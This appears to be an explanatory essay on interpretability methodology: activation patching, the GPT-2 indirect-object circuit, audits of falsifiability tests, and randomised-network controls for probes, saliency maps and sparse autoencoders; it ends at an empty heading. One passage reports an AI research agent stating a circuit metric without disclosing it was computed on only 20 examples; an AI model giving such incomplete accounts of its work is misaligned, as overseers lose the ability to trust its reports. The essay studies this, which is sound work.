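# Why disconfirming tests go unrun in interpretability research

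## What an interpretability claim says and what would count against it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Researchers claim that a particular part does a particular job, for example that a neuron in an image classifier detects curves, or that a few dozen components in a language model identify which of two people a sentence is about. They hope to use these explanations to find and fix faults in models and to predict how models will behave on untested inputs. Researchers have had to narrow or withdraw several well-known claims, often because of a test that someone could have run when the claim first appeared. It is hard to discuss why those tests come late or never without knowing what the claims assert and what results would count against them.

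### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and uses it to produce a new number, called its activation. Training sets the weights, rather than a programmer, which is why the network's computation needs explaining.

Language models of the GPT family also have attention heads. The model treats a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each head "attends" to some earlier tokens more than others and carries information from them to later positions. Blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, sit between the layers of heads. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers of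 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

Much of the vocabulary for what researchers find inside neural networks comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image-recognition network InceptionV1. The essay defines a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a single neuron or a weighted mix of several. It claims that features typically respond to something a person can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Work on language models uses "circuit" more coarsely, for a subset of whole components such as attention heads.

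Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and suspected a cause they named superposition, in which the network saves neurons by spreading one feature over several that mainly detect something else. For example, they found a car feature spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The current tool for separating such mixtures is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network that takes in a vector of N activations and rebuilds it through a hidden layer with more than N units, few of them active at once. Researchers then interpret the hidden layer as a dictionary of concepts.

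### Switching parts off and swapping them

Observing a component's activity yields only correlations, so researchers intervene on the component to learn whether it affects the output. The cruder method is ablation, in which they replace the component's activation with a fixed value and measure how the output changes. Some use zero, but zero is arbitrary and later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual level, so many researchers use its average activation over a set of texts instead.

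Activation patching is more selective, because it borrows the replacement value from a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break it into three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs in some key respect, and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored from the clean run.

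If the third output moves back towards the clean one, the component carries information about whatever differs between the prompts. The usual yardstick is the logit difference (LD), the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and the patching effect is the share of the lost difference that the patch restores:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

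In the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mary's logit exceeds John's by 3.5. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the difference drops to −3.5. If patching in one head's output from the clean run raises the difference to −2.1, the effect is (−2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 1.4 / 7 = 0.2, which means that head restores a fifth of the behaviour.

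Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows whether a component suffices to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows whether the behaviour depends on it. Neither result implies the other. If two heads do the same job in parallel, corrupting either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would conclude that neither head matters. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda got different lists of important heads for the same task when they swapped a name and when they added random noise to the name.

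### The circuit for indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences of this type, a task it calls indirect object identification (IOI). A sentence introduces two people, one of them then gives something away, and the next word should be the other's name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

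A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the 144 heads carry out this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction Heads, working with Previous Token Heads, produce the same signal by another route. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, which the researchers speculate may hedge against confident mistakes.

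The seventh class of heads came from a failed prediction. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once to check for copies they had missed. If those heads alone had been moving the name, the behaviour should have collapsed, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the team added eight of them to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. This was probably both a discovery and a repair to the original claim, and the enlarged circuit needed its own tests.

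The team used three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C is left working and every head outside it is held at its average activation over similar sentences with three unrelated names. M is the whole model.

- Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone performs like the model, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness asks whether the two still match after the same damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
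- Minimality asks whether each head earns its place: for some set K, removing the head on top of K should change the circuit's performance noticeably.

The faithfulness gap between the circuit and the model was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. On minimality, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though the effect of some heads was small. The circuit did worse on completeness. Wang and colleagues found only small mismatches when they chose the sets K at random or by whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which picks heads one by one to maximize the mismatch, found sets with mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the entire effect. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests" and that gaps in their understanding remained.

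The team deserves credit for building a test that could count against its own claim and for reporting that it did. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), an audit of causal claims in the field, nonetheless codes the team's paper as having no falsifiability test, even though completeness comes first in the audit's own list of the assumptions behind patching claims.

### What a high faithfulness score leaves open

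A score of 87% is strong evidence that these heads can do the task, but it doesn't rule out that other sets of heads might do it too. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness despite missing half of the explanation.

Wang and colleagues' own data contain something close to a real case. They scored a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, half the full set, which left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and some heads from other classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Random and class-wise knockouts showed that the naive circuit was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large failures in both. One likely reason the naive circuit scored well is that it lacks the Negative heads, since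 Heimersheim and Nanda warn that leaving such heads out can make a half-found circuit look whole. The score also depends on parts of the model outside the circuit, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they measured it. They had found that the model cannot do the task once all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

Nobody can list every rival explanation of a large model's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. The experiment cannot establish whether this problem is better or worse in language models, but it does show that meeting the field's usual criteria does not guarantee a unique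 explanation.

There is also a mathematical reason why rivals survive, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out for experiments that patch one component at a time. Let head A feed head B, and boil their outputs down to two numbers, a and b. Say that B normally follows A by the rule b = ma + c, and that A's value on the clean prompt is a₀. Patch A alone, and B recomputes by its rule, so b − ma − c = 0. Patch B alone, and A stays where it was, so a − a₀ = 0. Now take any theory of how the output depends on a and b, and add to it some multiple of

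(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

The added term is zero in both experiments, so the old and new theories agree on every single-patch measurement and differ only when a researcher changes both heads at once. In 185 runs on real models (GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models), single patches always had some power to distinguish the theories that Kadu and colleagues considered, but it was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the difference due to the added term was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when both components changed together.

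### Disconfirming tests

A disconfirming test is one whose possible results include some that would count against the claim. Faithfulness qualifies, since a badly chosen set of heads would score poorly, but it can rule out very little. What a test can rule out depends on the claim as much as on the experiment. Lee and colleagues require a falsifiable claim to have a stable component to intervene on, predictable effects of the intervention, and clear criteria for success and failure. Clear criteria are the easiest of these to neglect. Wang and colleagues, for example, wanted incompleteness to be "small" but gave no threshold. A mismatch of 3.09 is too large on any reading, but whether a 1% contribution is enough to keep a head in the circuit is a matter of judgment.

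Not all experiments are meant to be tests of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching from confirmatory patching. Exploratory patching sweeps over components one at a time to see which look important, while confirmatory patching disables everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. An exploratory sweep can hardly fail, because some component always ranks highest. This is fine as long as nobody mistakes the result for confirmation.

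Five kinds of disconfirming test matter most for claims about circuits and features. The table applies each to the IOI circuit.

| Kind of test | What it would mean for the IOI circuit | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | Repeat the search and scoring on a network known to lack the mechanism, such as GPT-2 small with random weights | The search returns an equally convincing circuit |
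| Negative control | Change something that should make no difference if the account is right | The output shifts anyway |
| Rival explanation | Find a case in which two accounts predict different outputs | The output fits the rival |
| Prediction on new data | Work out from the circuit where the model should go wrong on unfamiliar sentences | The model makes no such error |
| Simpler baseline | Score a smaller or cruder circuit in the same way | The cruder circuit does as well |

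Wang and colleagues ran some version of four of these. Their prediction on new data was that a model that finds the answer by detecting a repeated name should make more errors when both names repeat. When they inserted a middle sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. As a negative control, to check whether any extra sentence would have that effect, they inserted one that mentioned John instead, and the error rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model finds the answer this way, but weaker evidence for the division of labour among the heads, and the team conceded that someone could have found the sentences that cause errors without knowing the circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the extra "Mary", a pattern that the original analysis had not covered.

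The team tested a rival explanation at a finer level, asking whether the S-Inhibition Heads transmit the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. They built datasets that kept one signal while scrambling or reversing the other, and patched in the heads' outputs from those datasets. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), where a signal counts as 1 if intact and −1 if reversed. So the heads send both signals, and position has more than twice the effect of the name. The simpler baseline was the naive circuit, which did as well as the full circuit on the hardest test.

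The paper has no null model. The nearest thing to one is a comparison between heads in GPT-2 small. In a check of what each head would write if it attended fully to a name, the Name Movers reproduced the name more than 95% of the time, and an average head did so less than 20% of the time. This shows that the Name Movers are unusual among heads, but it cannot show that the same search would find nothing in a network with no such mechanism.

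### Early calls for claims that could fail

Researchers were calling for such tests before the IOI circuit was published. In 2020, Olah and colleagues observed that interpretability had no agreed way of judging its results. They suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, and holding empirical claims to a standard of falsifiability. They called claims about circuits "very much falsifiable" because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. However, statements about a small circuit cover far less than statements about a whole model.

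Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence for their curve detectors, some of which could more easily have counted against the claim than others. Showing the images that excite a neuron most could hardly have counted against the claim that it detects curves. Showing it straight lines and sharp corners could have, but the neurons did not respond strongly to them. They also set all the weights by hand according to their theory and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. They left the weight-editing test for another circuit, which recognises dog heads facing left or right, to a future article, which shows that a claim can be falsifiable before anyone reports the test that could disprove it. They were also unapologetic about speculating. They cited the biologist Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 made three claims about cells, of which two have lasted and one was badly wrong, and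 they noted that the discovery of cells was itself a qualitative result.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) made a stronger criticism, starting from the unreliability of intuition in high dimensions. In a bell curve with many dimensions, nearly all the mass lies in a thin shell far from the centre, not near the middle as people tend to picture it. Neural networks are also high-dimensional, but researchers were explaining them through pictures and single examples. They assumed that the method reflects the model and that the example is typical, and seldom checked either assumption. Attractive pictures make this worse because they give a feeling of understanding even when they are inaccurate. The paper also criticized the field for measuring too little and running too few experiments on whether explanations help the people they are meant for.

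Leavitt and Morcos supported this with two case studies, one on saliency maps and one on single neurons with an identifiable function. Saliency maps are heat maps of the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, but many barely changed when researchers randomised the model's weights. In the second case, one team had reported a "sentiment neuron" in a text model, but when another team ablated it, the network detected sentiment about as well as before. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. The networks largely did without such neurons and sometimes performed better.

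Their remedy is easiest to see in the example they build up, in which a hypothesis gets stronger step by step:

1. Very weak: selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. "Foundation" is so vague that no result could contradict it.
2. Weak: if selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. This could turn out false, but finding a few proves little without knowing how many would arise by chance.
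3. Average: if selectivity is necessary for accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.
4. Strong: ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective they are. If networks rely instead on combinations of neurons, ablating the combined direction should do more damage.

The last version includes a rival explanation and the result that would favour that rival. The expectation that knocking out the Name Movers would wreck IOI performance is at the third step of this scale. It turned out to be wrong, and the team had no rival explanation ready, so they had to find the backup heads afterwards.

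Leavitt and Morcos chose cases that had already gone wrong, so their paper is weak evidence of how common the problem was. They still called intuition an indispensable first step. Six years later, Lee and colleagues judge that causal and mechanistic methods come closer to the standard than the heat maps did, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable.

### Four ways a test can be missing

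When a paper lacks a test that would have mattered, there are four possible histories, and they have different causes.

A disconfirming test may go unrun because nobody has thought of it. In 2026 Kadu and colleagues proposed a direct test of whether a Name Mover's effect stays the same when an S-Inhibition Head changes. The IOI circuit did well, with a median shift of 2.62%. Statisticians who study causal mediation already had a close equivalent of the test. The obstacle in a case like this is a lack of knowledge, or too little contact between fields.

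In other cases, the researchers thought of the test but did not run it. Wang and colleagues, for example, list further checks on the weights of their Duplicate Token and Induction Heads that they omitted "due to time constraints". Such tests go unrun because time and money are limited and other things compete for them, including the rewards for moving on to the next result.

Researchers can also run a test and decide not to include it in the paper, and outsiders have almost no way to detect this. Nothing suggests that this happened with IOI, where the team published its most damaging number.

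Finally, some tests can't be run with the compute or methods available. Strictly defined, completeness requires checking every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets, and each check has to be averaged over many sentences, so Wang and colleagues tested only samples. Other limits come from method rather than compute. Leavitt and Morcos had to invent their training penalty because ablating neurons in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn them in the first place. These limits change, so a test that was once impossible may have become feasible a few years later without anyone having run it.

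Most of the reasons a test might be missing from a paper are indistinguishable to a reader unless the researchers explain them. The IOI paper, for example, has no null model, and a reader cannot tell whether the researchers never considered one, ran out of time, or tried one and left it out.

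## Audits of how often papers report a test that could fail

Reading many papers can give a rough idea of how often disconfirming tests are missing, but it cannot settle why. Lin and Liu published such an audit in May 2026, and nobody seems to have done a larger or newer one for mechanistic interpretability alone.

Their standard comes from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates causes and effects from data. Suppose an economist claims that a training course raises wages. People who sign up may be more ambitious than people who don't, so a difference in wages proves little by itself. The economist states some assumptions, for example that one person's wage does not depend on whether someone else took the course, and that among similar people, taking the course was unrelated to what they would have earned without it. If the assumptions hold, the economist can work out the size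 of the effect from the data, and economists call the effect identified.

Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to routinely state the assumptions behind their causal claims, whatever theory of causation they prefer. They admit that economists still argue about identification, but those arguments concern assumptions that everyone can see. They did not count how many economics papers state their assumptions, so their figures for interpretability have no comparison group.

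### The ten papers

The pair hand-picked ten papers to cover four kinds of work: circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction (which matches a network's internals to a simple algorithm) and probing (which looks for where a network encodes a concept). The papers came from machine learning conferences, a workshop and the AI company Anthropic's online research series. One coder made four judgments about each paper.

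| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim, and does it give a basis for identifying the cause? | 0 explicit with a basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implied, 0 with no causal claim |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Is there a falsifiability test? | 0 yes, 3 with only a sensitivity analysis (a check on how far the conclusion depends on an assumption), 7 with neither |
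| Does a validation score, such as faithfulness, stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

The two papers that distinguished scores from assumptions were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu infer that researchers make this distinction only when they are studying it.

### Validation is not identification

One of the ten papers illustrates the audit's slogan, "Validation is not identification." *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. The project scored each explanation on ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real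 activations.

Now take a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the explanation does well on them. The mistake can show up only if one of the random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small.

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001 (an invented figure), the chance that the test includes such an excerpt is about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation gets a perfect score about 199 times out of 200. But on a test with equal numbers of sentences containing "2000" and "2001", the explanation is wrong half the time. A high score supports the explanation only if the excerpts include cases where a wrong explanation would fail.

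Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the phrases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only 50% of the phrases the neuron responded to. Higher-scoring explanations did no better on this test than lower-scoring ones.

Even a perfect description of when a neuron is active would not show that the model uses the neuron. To test whether it does, the team gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied.

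Similarly, a high faithfulness score does not prove a claim about a circuit, because another route through the model can do the same job.

### Errors in the coding

The audit's most striking figure, its count of zero falsifiability tests, is wrong. At least five of the seven papers that Lin and Liu code as having neither a falsifiability test nor a sensitivity analysis include tests that could have counted against the papers' claims.

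The IOI paper is one of the five, with its completeness test. The pair also write that Wang and colleagues never addressed the worry that patching might activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. But the Backup Name Mover Heads are more or less such a pathway, and the IOI paper has a section on them.

The paper by Huang and colleagues is another odd case, because the whole paper tests other people's explanations, and most of the results went against those explanations.

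In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested four rival explanations of how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two limits. Each explanation was an algorithm that would solve the task perfectly. They searched the network for parts that matched each algorithm's steps, and measured how often swapping values in the network had the effect the algorithm predicted. Two algorithms that compare the price with the limits scored at least 85%, the model's own accuracy. The other two, one of which measures the distance from the midpoint, peaked at about 72%, against roughly 60% for a random baseline, and the team rejected them. They also repeated the search at a position just before the price appears, where they expected to find nothing.

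In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) compared three automatic methods for finding circuits, including one of their own. As a null model, they also tried the methods on networks whose trained weights they had reset. All three methods got closer to the full model's behaviour on trained networks than on reset ones. But the two older methods also had some success on the reset networks, at least in some settings, which the team took as a sign that these methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

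In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a similar control to check whether the interpretable features they had found came from the language model or just from patterns in the text. They shuffled the model's weights and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. If the new features had been as rich as the original ones, that would have counted heavily against the team's claim.

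The coder may have been looking only for tests of identification assumptions, not for tests of the claims themselves. That would explain some of these codings, but it can't explain the one for the IOI paper, because Lin and Liu list completeness as an identification assumption.

The pair also make factual errors. They describe Bricken and colleagues' work as a study of GPT-2, but it used a one-layer model. They give the number of heads in the IOI study as 10, but the circuit has 26. They write that Huang and colleagues ablated neurons and assumed that single neurons were the right unit to study. In fact, that team swapped the neurons' values between prompts and ended by questioning whether neurons are the right unit. None of these mistakes changes a count directly, but they make it hard to trust codings that depend on a close reading.

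### The 30-paper round

To see whether the pattern held more widely, two people independently coded 30 papers. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. A validation score stood in for the assumptions in 19 papers if we take the more lenient label wherever the coders disagreed, and in 26 if we take the harsher one. Lin and Liu give no count of falsifiability tests for this round.

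The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of work. An abstract cannot contain a dedicated section, so the count of zero was almost guaranteed and is no evidence about the main texts. The pair disclose what the coders read but still call this zero their robust finding.

The coders also disagreed a good deal. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would get by chance:

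κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper discloses its assumptions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for the use of validation scores, 0.52 for falsifiability and 0.56 for the type of causal claim. When another person later recoded the 30 papers, kappa against the settled labels was only 0.08 for assumptions, barely better than chance, and 0.25 for validation scores.

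Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on assumptions strengthens their case, because it shows that papers do not state assumptions clearly enough for readers to recognise them. That may be part of the reason, but vague coding rules, or abstracts too short to discuss assumptions, would produce the same disagreement. And if high agreement would also have supported their case, the result did not test it.

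The audit is still useful. Its finding that none of the ten papers has a section on identification assumptions is probably right, because that round covered main texts and checking for such a section takes little judgment. It also seems likely that researchers often offer a good score as support for a causal claim without explaining what else would have to be true. The share of papers that do this could be anywhere from half to nearly nine in ten, depending on the sample and the rule for counting them. A fairer description of the ten papers is that most contain tests that could fail, but none sets out in one place the assumptions that connect those tests to the causal claim.

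### Larger surveys of explainable AI

Researchers have surveyed explainable AI, the wider field of methods for making a model's decisions understandable to people, on a much larger scale. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% relied on anecdotal evidence alone, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with human users. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

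Practice seems to have improved. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period. Two earlier surveys that Nauta and colleagues cite found proper evaluation in just 5% and 21% of papers, though the choice of conferences may account for part of the difference.

A quantitative evaluation can still be undemanding. In 73 papers, the authors measured only one property of their explanations, often whether the explanation matched what people expected. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because an accurate explanation of a model that reasons badly will also look wrong. A more telling test, which many saliency maps failed, is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. Nauta and colleagues list only five papers that used this test, out of the 361 they searched for evaluation methods. They skipped appendices, so they would have missed any controls reported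 only there. The test also dates from 2018, so the earliest papers could not have used it.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Authors claimed to have run experiments on whether their explanations were faithful to the model in 56% of the papers, and claimed a user study in 11%. About 19% of the papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, but the team gives no separate results for them. The language model recorded only what authors claimed to have done, so the 56% includes weak experiments along with strong ones. The team agreed with 88% of the 25 answers it checked by hand, which is reassuring, but 25 is a very small sample of more than 12,000 answers.

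*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure. Of the 18,254 papers found through a keyword search, only 128, or 0.7%, included a human study. This is largely compatible with the 22% in the earlier review, because Suh and colleagues divided by every paper that matched their keywords, while Nauta and colleagues divided by papers that introduced a new method. The figure matters less for mechanistic interpretability, since a user study tests whether an explanation helps people, and an explanation can help people feel they understand a model without being true of it.

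### Tests and reasons that papers leave out

All these surveys rely on what authors chose to report, so they miss any control that a team ran but left out of the paper.

Running the code behind a paper reveals a little more. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated checker that does this for interpretability research by AI agents. In one case, an agent reported a measure of how well a circuit worked without mentioning that it had calculated the measure on only the first 20 examples. Across the study, the implementation did not match the plan in 23.3% of cases. The rate may be quite different for human researchers. Rerunning code also cannot uncover an experiment whose code nobody shared.

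Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. This is some evidence that people skip tests partly because they don't know how to run them and partly because they accept results they expected, but the sample is small and only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability.

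## Control experiments on the methods themselves

An audit can show that a paper lacks a control, but not whether the control would have changed the conclusion. Several teams have tried to find out by running controls on the field's standard methods. Some of the results cast doubt on the methods, or at least on the scores that researchers use to judge them.

### The randomised-network test

The simplest control is a null model: the researcher repeats the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Whatever the analysis finds there must come from the input, the architecture or the method itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses in a dead fish, turns this idea into a statistical test for any interpretability method:

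1. Run the method on the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation fits, for example the faithfulness of a circuit.
2. Make B copies of the network, each with fresh random weights.
3. Run the same method on every copy and record the same score.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

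A small p means the method rarely returns a result this strong when there is nothing to find. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher wants to show that a language model represents whether a film review is positive. The researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and it classifies 680 of 1,000 new reviews correctly. Half the reviews are positive, so guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16. The probe is more than 11 standard deviations above chance. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on each of 20 random networks. These probes score between 63% and 71%, and six reach 68% or more, so p = (1 + 6) / (20 + 1) = 0.33. The original probe can read sentiment from the model's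 activations, but these results are no evidence that the model learned to represent it. Even a random network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "awful", and a probe can learn which activations go with which rating.

*Dead Salmons* tested BERT, an early Google language model, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews and compared it with 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. They did not beat the random copies by a statistically significant margin on any layer, although the gap widened in later layers and might have been significant in a larger experiment. When the probes had to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, only those on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

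The test can also support a claim. The team trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a model from Pythia, a family of open language models. This time they randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced that to about 38%. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the randomised one, so it computes something about location beyond what its embeddings contain. If the team had randomised the embeddings too, the trained model would probably have looked more impressive, because its advantage would have included information already in the embeddings. So researchers need to report what they randomised as well as whether the model passed.

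### Saliency maps in 2018

The test is older than most of the methods in this section. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied two versions of it to saliency maps. The first replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The second shuffled the training images' labels and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That model has learned nothing about what the objects look like, so an explanation of its decisions should differ from an explanation of a normal model's.

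Plain gradient maps and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps however much of the network the team randomised. Their output closely resembled that of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", which may be why nobody had noticed the problem. Guided Backpropagation was about four years old by then, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a project that had used it to help detect shadows in ultrasound scans.

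Some methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. But the map also marks each pixel as counting for or against the answer. When the team took those signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as it randomised the top layers, a change that visual inspection alone would have missed.

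A failed test is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on composite images in which only one of the objects determined the label. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map should look like.

Some researchers adopted the test. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports running it on every method it compares, and all of them passed. But Nauta and colleagues found few papers that had used it. Researchers who train probes on language models had a similar control at about the same time, and *Dead Salmons* cites comparisons from 2018 and 2019 with random networks or embeddings. The idea was already familiar in two neighbouring areas when sparse autoencoders arrived.

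### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, in work such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues ran a random-weights control that year, and the results supported the method, but the model had only one layer.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

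- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- a copy with random weights everywhere except in the embeddings
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token at the input, so that no word had a consistent meaning

The last version was a negative control, on which any sound score should be no better than chance. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer it read had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens.

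The team scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, based on examples of text that activated it. The team then gave the model passages with certain words marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether those words had activated the feature. This scoring method is common because SAEs have far too many features for people to check by hand.

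In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, which is closer to what Bricken and colleagues found. So the control came out well on a tiny model but not on larger ones, and the 2023 result would have misled anyone who relied on it.

The features from random and trained models differed more than their scores did. Many features from the random models responded to a single word, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers", which made them easy to explain. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still matched their explanations well. Heap and colleagues conclude that SAEs do learn something from trained models that they can't learn from random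 ones, but that the average score doesn't show it. They therefore changed the paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which sounds like a criticism of the autoencoders, to one about the failure of the metrics.

Some of the explanations were also poor. One feature in a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

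Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks contain interpretable features because language is already sparse, since any given word appears rarely, and random layers preserve this structure or even strengthen it. They found some support for both ideas in small artificial examples but did not settle which matters more. If they are right, the problem may be smaller for other kinds of data. They cite a 2024 study of models trained on chess games in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

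### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

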